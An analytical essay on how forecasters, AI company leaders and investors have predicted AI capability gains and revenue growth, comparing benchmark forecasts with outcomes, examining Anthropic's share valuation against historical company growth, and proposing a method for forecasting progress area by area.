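In a survey run between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The gap in ability between GPT-5.2 and earlier models may be smaller than it looks because, as one reader pointed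 out, this set had only 15 problems. The previous leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth nearly 7 points, so the median expert's forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers.

The other forecast concerned software time horizons. The panel used a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3.1 hours.

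The experts' figure implies a doubling about every 215 days, which is slower than METR's average of 196 days since 2019 and much slower than the 131 days it had measured since 2023. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have reached about 5.8 hours by the end of December. So the typical expert did not extrapolate the recent speed-up.

Panel members have since raised their expectations. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters moved up 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale and experts moved up 0.20. Superforecasters had started lower, so the two groups are now closer together. The median expert still does not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster does not expect it until 2028.

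Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his forecasts with those of other groups. Of the five he covered in most detail, three fell within the ranges he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. The two misses were FrontierMath, described earlier, and LiveCodeBench Pro, where his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average in every group. He reports that the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 was 53%, which is higher than the institute's figure for GPT-5.2. He expected the 80% time horizon to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, roughly what the 131-day doubling time implies.

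The largest miss Todd reports is in unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

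For at least one capability, forecasting itself, a plain trend line was much closer than most human forecasts in this record. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Models were improving by 0.016 a year, and the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended that trend to predict that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, so the predicted date was slightly late.

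Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI capabilities well did so largely by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the resulting forecasts sounded like science fiction. She adds that their forecasts about politics and culture were much worse.

### Those who expected too much

Some forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He found that it would have worked well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The error at the upper end is large, because a one-year delay equals nearly three doublings if time horizons double every 131 days.

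AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The site is small and unsigned, and it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a little optimistic, so the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to.

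Leaders' statements are poor data for both kinds of error. Few name a benchmark or an agreed test, and leaders have reasons to sound confident when raising money. They also tend to talk about AI in general, or about coding, so their forecasts show little about how far apart they expect different capabilities to be.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a better case because its writers made many measurable predictions and later graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The February estimate weighted every category equally. Weighting every prediction equally instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

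The same person can also err in opposite directions in successive years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey although she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 appeared, so o3's results cannot explain her optimism. For 2026 she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she judged this forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

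### Forecasts sorted by area

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are unusual because they cover very different kinds of work. In January she named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August.

| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
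|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Making games | A simple two-hour story game | Probably done | A ten-hour game of high quality | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done, possible by December |
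| Logistics | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had forecast. A rough count barely supports this. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, four easy and one hard. Sixty percent of the period had passed by August, so about three successes would have been on schedule. There were four if the story game and the journal paper count, but only two if they don't, which would put AI behind her forecast.

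Both doubtful cases depend on judgement. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs, but several people told the forecaster that the systems could not yet explain the results well enough to write the paper. She had meant the mathematics more than the writing, so she counted this case as beaten in spirit. She also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, which disagreed about the other case, the birthday party.

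The differences between areas are clearer than the total. Mathematics was far ahead of Cotra's forecast, the two kinds of game were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Mathematics was already one of the fastest areas before she made the forecast. In 2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad without solving its hardest problem, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 40%. When a field speeds up, a forecaster with extrapolation bias underestimates the slow areas most, but Cotra underestimated a fast one most, which suggests she assumed too little persistence.

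This evidence comes from one forecaster and one surprising area, and the tasks are not equally hard. For example, she thinks she set the two video tasks too close together. As with METR's tests, though, a likely cause of the difference is that a program can check answers in mathematics but not in logistics. An area with a lasting advantage of that kind should have high persistence, and its lead would be a reason to expect it to stay ahead.

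Todd's record shows a similar tendency. His two bad misses were both in fast-advancing areas, mathematics and competitive programming. On a slower-moving measure, the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, most panel members expected 4% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which was within Todd's range. The forecasts underestimated the gap between what AI could do on tests and how much people used it.

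Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Testing whether these errors reflect extrapolation bias would require data on how fast each technology was growing before 2022. But if AI was already advancing faster than climate technology, participants expected too small a gap between them.

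An analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy found a similar split among AI forecasts in an earlier tournament with cash prizes. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

The evidence on spread error therefore conflicts. The clearest sign of extrapolation bias comes from the group that forecast FrontierMath just after o3, though up to half of their overestimate may come from a starting score that was too high. Over the following year and a half, forecasters more often underestimated progress in areas that were already advancing quickly. One difference is how long the trend had lasted. The o3 group had just watched a single score jump within weeks, and the laboratory experiments suggest that people overreact in that situation. The 2026 forecasters saw a faster trend that had already lasted a year or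 two, and many discounted it.

Method may matter as much as temperament. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Five months later, Cotra took Epoch AI's joint scale of many benchmarks, which had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and added another year of growth at about that rate. This corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, which she lowered to 80% because progress slows near the top. The record had reached 94% by September 2026. Cotra's method of extending the general trend and converting it into a score came much closer than Todd's direct forecast of the benchmark, but the comparison is uneven because she had newer data, including the 40% score at the end of 2025.

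### Who was asked, and about what

The forecasters in these records differ greatly. The AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Of its respondents, 73% had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost any other group. Optimism raises forecasts, which may be why their level error was small in a year of rapid progress. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than the other respondents and scored no better.

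The expert panel was chosen much more carefully but did worse at forecasting the overall level of progress. Choosing prominent experts therefore doesn't prevent forecasts that are too slow across the whole field. This doesn't show that expertise is useless, since experts were closer than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and some forecasts covered different periods.

The choice of questions also biases the results. Organisers pick benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, because a test with a top score of 98% leaves little to forecast. New benchmarks start near the bottom of their curve, just before scores climb fastest, so a forecaster who extrapolates in points will be too low on most questions she sees. Forecasters and AI developers are also both drawn to questions with clear answers. Cotra notes that she chose the tasks on her own list partly because they were easy to specify, and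 that such tasks are also easier for AI systems.

The forecasts scored so far cover almost no slow-moving areas. Nearly every question concerns mathematics, coding, general knowledge or simple computer use. The expert panel has asked about robotics, but those forecasts have not produced a comparable set of results, and none of these records covers driving. Testing for extrapolation bias requires forecast errors from areas with a wide range of past growth. Errors mostly from fast areas can show that forecasters underestimated progress in all of those areas, but they reveal very little about whether forecasters exaggerated the gap between fast and slow areas.

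## What investors in AI have assumed about growth

Unlike people who answer surveys about AI, investors risk money on their expectations. They also have to look much further ahead, because the value of a share depends on what the company will earn over decades. The prices they pay for shares in AI companies are therefore another record of how much growth they expect, though one harder to interpret than a list of benchmark forecasts.

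### Ability, sales and profits

Someone who buys shares in an AI developer is betting that its systems will become more capable, that customers will pay for the improvement, and that the company will make enough profit from those sales to justify the share price. If profits fall short, the investor has overpaid even if the systems improved and customers bought them.

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times the revenue of a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the higher value of notes that can become shares, so the net loss is a poor guide to the business. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, shrank from $2.1 billion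 to $693 million. Anthropic counted a profit of about 10% of revenue after also excluding employees' pay in shares and some charitable gifts.

Capability and sales have grown quickly, while profit depends on how one counts it. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading Anthropic's share sale, forecasts that the company's revenue will reach about $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Its analysts also expect Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing by then, or 58% of revenue. Even these very optimistic analysts do not expect positive free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, before 2030.

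### Revenue forecasts

Forecasters have greatly underestimated AI companies' sales. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, they predicted the combined annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

About half of that miss came from an outdated starting point. Respondents saw a figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast amounted to 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the miss arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Many respondents said they were extrapolating from past growth of two to three times a year, but growth then sped up.

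Forecasts of revenue for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd notes that the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which described an unusually fast path, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But revenue is the one forecast on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. His median for the leading developers at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

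That figure would require another doubling in the last months of the year, and growth has begun to slow. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

Anthropic's quarterly results show the slowdown more sharply. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Combined with the half-year total, those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters. An investor who extended the second quarter's growth would have expected $28 billion in the third, overreacting to the latest value as participants did in the laboratory experiments,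 even though almost every published forecast that year was too low. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times over a year.

### Forecasts for 2030 and the record of past companies

Companies and banks have published forecasts that run several years further.

| Forecast | Starting revenue | Forecast revenue | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, made in 2025 | $3.7 billion (2024) | $145 billion (2029) | 108% |
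| OpenAI, made in 2025 | $13 billion (2025) | $200 billion (2030) | 73% |
| OpenAI, made in 2026 | $13 billion (2025) | $284 billion (2030) | 85% |
| Oracle's cloud business | $10 billion (2025) | $166 billion (2030) | 75% |
| Goldman Sachs on Anthropic | $4.6 billion (2025) | $685 billion (2030) | 172% |

The Information reported OpenAI's 2026 forecast. The other figures for OpenAI and Oracle come from *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), which compares them with the growth of American public companies from 1950 to 2024. Across nearly 18,900 five-year periods for companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and no company came close to 108%. No company that started with more than $6.5 billion in sales reached 73%.

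An event that has never happened could still happen. One common rule sets an upper limit on its probability by dividing three by the number of cases, which here gives 0.016%. But the same companies appear many times in the records. Counting each of the 2,229 companies only once raises the limit to 0.13%, which is still tiny.

If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, it will take in about $50 billion for the year, up from $4.6 billion in 2025. Even if annual revenue then stayed at that level through 2030, it would have grown by an average of 61% a year since 2025. Only about one company in a thousand has grown at 55% to 60% a year for five years. A forecast based only on past companies would have been badly wrong within a year.

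The historical record is a better guide to the future growth of large companies than of small ones, because large companies' growth rates vary less. In a May 2026 follow-up, Morgan Stanley stressed that past results don't rule out OpenAI's forecast. It also noted that there have been many disruptive inventions since 1950, and that most of the companies with the fastest sales growth grew by buying other companies.

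Goldman's analysts assumed that Anthropic's revenue growth would slow steadily rather than continue at its recent rate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) lists their projections as $52 billion for 2026, $136 billion for 2027 and $442 billion for 2029. Projected growth is about 160% in 2027, averages 80% a year over the next two years, and falls to 55% in 2030. The 2030 total is so large because they expect the slowdown to be gradual. Anthropic's own internal forecast for 2028 was reportedly $190 billion to $200 billion, below what Goldman's figures imply for that year.

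All of these numbers come from sources with a stake in them. Goldman earns fees from the share sale, and Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that AI companies may announce grand plans partly to discourage competitors from building data centres. Some of the forecasts aren't based on any past trend. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026. The Information reports that the company expects them to bring in $2.4 billion this year and $102 billion in 2030, more than a third of its forecast revenue. The investor Jim Chanos suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses".

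### What Anthropic's share price requires

Investors' expectations have to be inferred from prices. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and closed its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion. The price later fell to $73.85 and then rose to $124.17, according to *Anthropic切入40万亿知识市场 长期增长潜力可期*, published by the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN on 5 December 2026. With the same number of shares, a price of $124.17 values Anthropic at about $1.664 trillion.

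The earlier calculation for a share priced at 100 times earnings also works here, with the same assumptions (a 10% yearly return, no dividends and a price of 20 times earnings after ten years). But it needs an extra step because Anthropic has little profit to start from.

1. After ten years the company must be worth $1.664 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or about $4.32 trillion.
2. At 20 times earnings, it must then earn about $216 billion a year.
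3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it needs revenue of about $863 billion.
4. Its latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Reaching $863 billion takes growth of 28.9% a year for ten years.

The profit margin matters a great deal.

| Share of revenue kept as profit | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,158 billion | 41% |
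| 25% | $863 billion | 29% |
| 40% | $539 billion | 23% |

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 19% in the second quarter, before deducting tax and employees' pay in shares, so assuming a margin of 25% after all costs is generous.

In Mauboussin and Callahan's data, companies that started with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion grew by an average of 5.7% a year over the next five years, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Anthropic would have to grow by 29% a year, 2.4 standard deviations above that average, for ten years and from sales several times larger. In data that Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok published in 2003, about one in twenty surviving companies increased their earnings that fast over ten years.

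The required growth is lower if the forecasts are right. If Anthropic reached $195 billion in 2028, the middle of its reported internal forecast, it would need to grow 20% a year for the following eight years. If it reached Goldman's figure for 2030, it would need to grow only 4% a year after that. At today's price, investors are therefore counting on much less growth than Goldman forecasts, but much more than most large companies have achieved.

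These sums leave out two sources of dilution for shareholders. The first is stock options, which will add to the number of shares when their holders use them. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic's prospectus supported two valuations. With options counted, the offer price of up to $78 a share valued the company at $1.4 trillion. On the same basis, $124.17 a share values it at about $2.2 trillion, and the growth required rises to 33% a year. The second is new shares that Anthropic may have to sell, since it has $232 billion in cash against nearly $901 billion in infrastructure commitments, most of which its customers or future investors will have to cover.

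Wall Street analysts expect the share price to go higher. On the first day of trading, five analysts who rated the shares a buy had an average target of about $116. By 5 December, fifteen analysts had an average target of $152.78, and the highest target was $300. The average target had risen by 32% and the share price by 28%. Different analysts made up the two groups, but the pattern is consistent with analysts raising their targets because the price had gone up.

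### Whether investors favoured the faster grower

Extrapolation bias should lead investors to pay too much for a fast-growing company relative to a slower one. OpenAI and Anthropic provide a small test, because both raised money in early 2026. In February, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, on revenue of $14 billion a year. In March, they valued OpenAI at $852 billion, on revenue of $24 billion a year. Both valuations come from Peers, a columnist at The Information, and Anthropic's revenue comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

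Investors valued Anthropic at 27 times its yearly revenue and OpenAI at 36 times, although Anthropic's revenue had grown ninefold in 2025 and OpenAI's only about fourfold. Anthropic then kept growing faster, with its annualised revenue rising from $30 billion in April to $65 billion at the end of July, while OpenAI's rose from $24 billion to a little over $40 billion by August. Investors who extrapolated from 2025 would have paid more for Anthropic and done better.

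Two companies are too few to prove much, and investors had a sensible reason to discount Anthropic's revenue. When customers buy through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from such sales.

Investors also grew more cautious as Anthropic's sales rose. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, with annualised revenue of $47 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). The valuation was $21 per dollar of revenue. This ratio had fallen to $19 by the first day of public trading, though the December price brought it back to $24. One would expect the ratio to fall if investors thought growth would slow.

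### Which capabilities the money backs

Shares in Anthropic or OpenAI are mainly a bet on overall AI progress, because each company sells the same models for coding, writing, research and much else. Their valuations therefore do not show which capabilities investors are paying for. If one area stalls, the developer can sell more of another, so its shareholders are partly protected if they misjudge which areas will advance. Investors in a company that makes only driverless cars, robots or medicines have no such protection, as the backers of Argo AI and Cruise found.

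Among the general developers, coding shows most clearly how money and progress are connected. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, launched publicly in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months. You and Bye suggest that AI coding tools crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the following quarter, and its valuation rose two and a half times between February and May. In this case investment followed both progress and sales, so investors were not simply betting on rising benchmark scores.

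You and Bye compare this spurt with the launch of ChatGPT, which lifted OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. Growth from coding tools could slow in the same way, or another kind of work could cross the same threshold and raise revenue again. An investor who treats coding's growth as typical of every capability assumes that each one will have a similar spurt.

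### The technology boom of the late 1990s

In the 1990s as well, investors paid record prices for companies expected to profit from new technology. While the boom was still under way, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2000), in *New Paradigm or Same Old Hype in Equity Investing?*, checked whether the companies' results justified the prices. They sorted American companies by size, then split each size group into growth stocks (their term for glamour stocks) and value stocks by the ratio of book value to price. They started measuring results 18 months after sorting, so a temporary rebound or slump would not distort them. The table gives averages for 1996 to 1998.

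| Group | Sales growth a year | Operating income growth a year | Shareholders' return a year | Price per dollar of sales, early 1996 and early 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 200, growth | 6.0% | 9.6% | 34.0% | $1.65 and $4.20 |
| Largest 200, value | 8.0% | 9.6% | 28.1% | $0.95 and $1.42 |
| Smallest 2,000, growth | 20.9% | 18.9% | 10.4% | $1.33 and $1.57 |
| Smallest 2,000, value | 12.7% | 16.6% | 19.7% | $0.58 and $0.60 |

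The small growth companies delivered the growth that investors wanted, but their shareholders earned the least. The companies' net income fell by 26% a year while their sales rose by 21%. Sales at large growth companies grew more slowly than the 10.3% that such companies had averaged since 1970, yet their shareholders earned 34% a year, mostly because investors became willing to pay two and a half times as much for each dollar of sales.

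Chan and his co-authors considered whether the technology had changed what companies could earn, so that high prices reflected future growth. They thought overexcited investors were a more likely explanation, because the results so far showed no sign of such a change. By November 1999, 25 of the 100 most valuable companies traded at more than seven times their yearly sales, compared with an average of two between 1970 and 1996. The Nasdaq index, which held many technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

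Anthropic is valued at 24 times its annualised revenue, which makes it far more expensive than the shares that alarmed Chan and colleagues. But their strongest argument does not apply to Anthropic, because its sales have grown more than tenfold in a year. The small growth companies are a closer warning, because their sales grew but the expected profits did not follow. Chan and colleagues observed that customers had gained enormously from the new technology and doubted that shareholders would gain as much. Many AI developers now compete for the same customers, which could push prices down and again pass the benefits to customers.

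### The case for a bubble and the case against

The sceptics mostly dispute profits and prices. The research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's share sale the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and valued the company at as little as $144 billion. A valuation that low requires either very thin profit margins or almost no further revenue growth, about 1% a year under the assumptions of the worked example.

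Michel Lerner, who heads a valuation research group at the bank UBS, argues more narrowly in MarketWatch's *AI stocks haven't played by the normal valuation rules* (2026) that high prices matter more when interest rates are high, because investors can earn more elsewhere. He says AI stocks have begun to lag for this reason. For example, if a buyer of Anthropic wants 12% a year instead of 10%, the growth required at a 25% margin rises from 29% to 31%. The buyer would probably also have to assume a lower final price-to-earnings ratio, which would raise the required growth further.

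The Baird analyst Rob Oliver, quoted in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), thinks sentiment about AI is "too bearish". The record of revenue forecasts supports him on sales, since even the AI Digest's optimistic respondents expected only about half the revenue that followed. You and Bye calculate that if the leading developers kept tripling their revenue, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They do not treat this as a forecast. Growth has to slow well before then unless AI transforms the whole economy.

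Most of the forecasts that proved too low covered only sales, and only a year or two ahead. Analysts' forecasts for ordinary companies were fairly accurate after one year but far too optimistic after five. A share price depends on sales and profits over ten years or more, so beating the early forecasts does not show that the price is right. Anthropic could exceed every revenue forecast for 2027 and still disappoint someone who paid $124.17 a share, if competition holds its profit margin at 10%.

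## How to forecast progress area by area

Anyone who depends on one AI capability needs a forecast for that area, unlike shareholders in a general AI developer. The evidence so far supports a five-step procedure for making one.

1. Choose a measure whose ceiling is far away. Near a ceiling, scores flatten even while ability keeps growing, so the trend is wrong before the forecast begins.
2. Estimate the average pace of the whole field. Most past forecasts of AI missed because they got this wrong.
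3. Shrink each area's own pace towards the average, using the rule introduced at the start. Part of any area's lead is luck or measurement error, which will not carry over.
4. Widen the range as the horizon grows, because yearly surprises add up and a small mistake about the pace compounds.
5. Adjust for known causes. If the reason for an area's lead will last, shrink it less.

### The measure and the average pace

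Many tests have little or no room left for improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, the model scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for an earlier model, which leaves some room for improvement, but not much.

One remedy is to build tests from problems that nobody has solved. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems must prove or disprove in the proof-checking language Lean within a fixed budget. The test leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a model that solves none of the problems might be close to solving several or far from solving any.

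Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, but they only work where longer tasks are harder. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driving software. In competitive programming, problems that took people longer were usually harder for AI. In video understanding, the length of the video hardly mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of how well the model understands video.

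A forecaster can estimate the average pace of progress from a scale that combines many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their scale by three years and got a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028. Their formula converts this to a time horizon of roughly 1,900 hours, or a year of full-time work, which is far longer than any task used to fit the formula.

The forecaster must also decide how far back the average should go. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, predicted the following months, then added one more result and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. An average that goes back to 2019 would therefore be too slow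 if reasoning models continue to lead.

### How forecast errors grow

The best test of the third and fourth steps comes from outside AI. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) starts with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and keeps the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Transistors became about 39% cheaper each year, while most of the chemicals became between 5% and 10% cheaper.

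*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* assumes that each technology improves at its own steady rate, with random yearly shocks that have permanent effects. For each past year, it averages the previous five yearly changes, extends that rate forward and compares the result with what happened. This gives 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Suppose *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock (measured on the logarithm of cost), τ is the horizon in years and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. Then

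average squared error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term in the bracket comes from shocks that will arrive before the forecast date. The second comes from error in the estimated rate, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. A longer record shrinks only the second term. The table shows the square root of the bracket, which is the typical error in multiples of *K*.

| Horizon | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
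|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year record | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 16-year record | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Estimating *K* from the same short record multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for a five-year record and 1.15 for a 16-year one.

Errors in the real forecasts grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, so the shocks canceled out more slowly than independent ones would. Errors also fell as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 years to 16, as they should if each technology's rate is stable. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

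Technologies largely kept their own rates of progress, whereas fast profit growth at companies soon faded. This supports extrapolation, but the sample slightly overstates the support because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The 13 they left out include nuclear power, which became more expensive.

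They also forecast each technology from its own history alone, so they did not test whether shrinkage would have helped. Their model does imply when it should. Let *V* be the variance of the true rates across areas. Averaging *m* years of changes leaves noise with a variance of *K*²/*m*, so the share of an observed difference that is real is

persistence = *V* / (*V* + *K*²/*m*)

If *V* and *K* are both 1, persistence is 0.67 with a two-year record and 0.89 with an eight-year record. Most AI areas have short records, so a forecaster should shrink their estimated rates toward the average across areas, even if the true rates never changed.

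Forecasts should have wider ranges for areas that are improving faster. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, with *K* rising by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

This procedure needs a past rate of progress, and some tasks have none. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ege Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some competence. He thinks it is badly misleading for tasks AI can't do at all, because it leads people to picture future AI as a better version of current AI.

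Erdil's main example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate was based on tasks that language models could already help with, and Erdil considers it reasonable only for a technology that remains limited to those tasks.

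Part of the problem is measurement. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0%, and so does a model twice as far below, so capability can rise for years while the score barely moves. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes someone who asks each new model for research ideas. If every idea falls short of what she would accept, she sees no progress, even when each model comes closer. Some jumps also follow a change in how people use a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly did much better once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

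Erdil starts from the human brain rather than a trend. The brain shows that a certain amount of computing and data is enough for human abilities, and he thinks AI developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take a total amount of computing between what developers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a limit he bases on physics and evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and that total rises a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then says the true figure is probably well above 10%.

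The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation gives 50% before halving. The method concerns human-level AI in general, so it gives no dates for particular tasks, but it does suggest an order. Erdil expects AI to master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, where evolution has given people very efficient algorithms. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that order.

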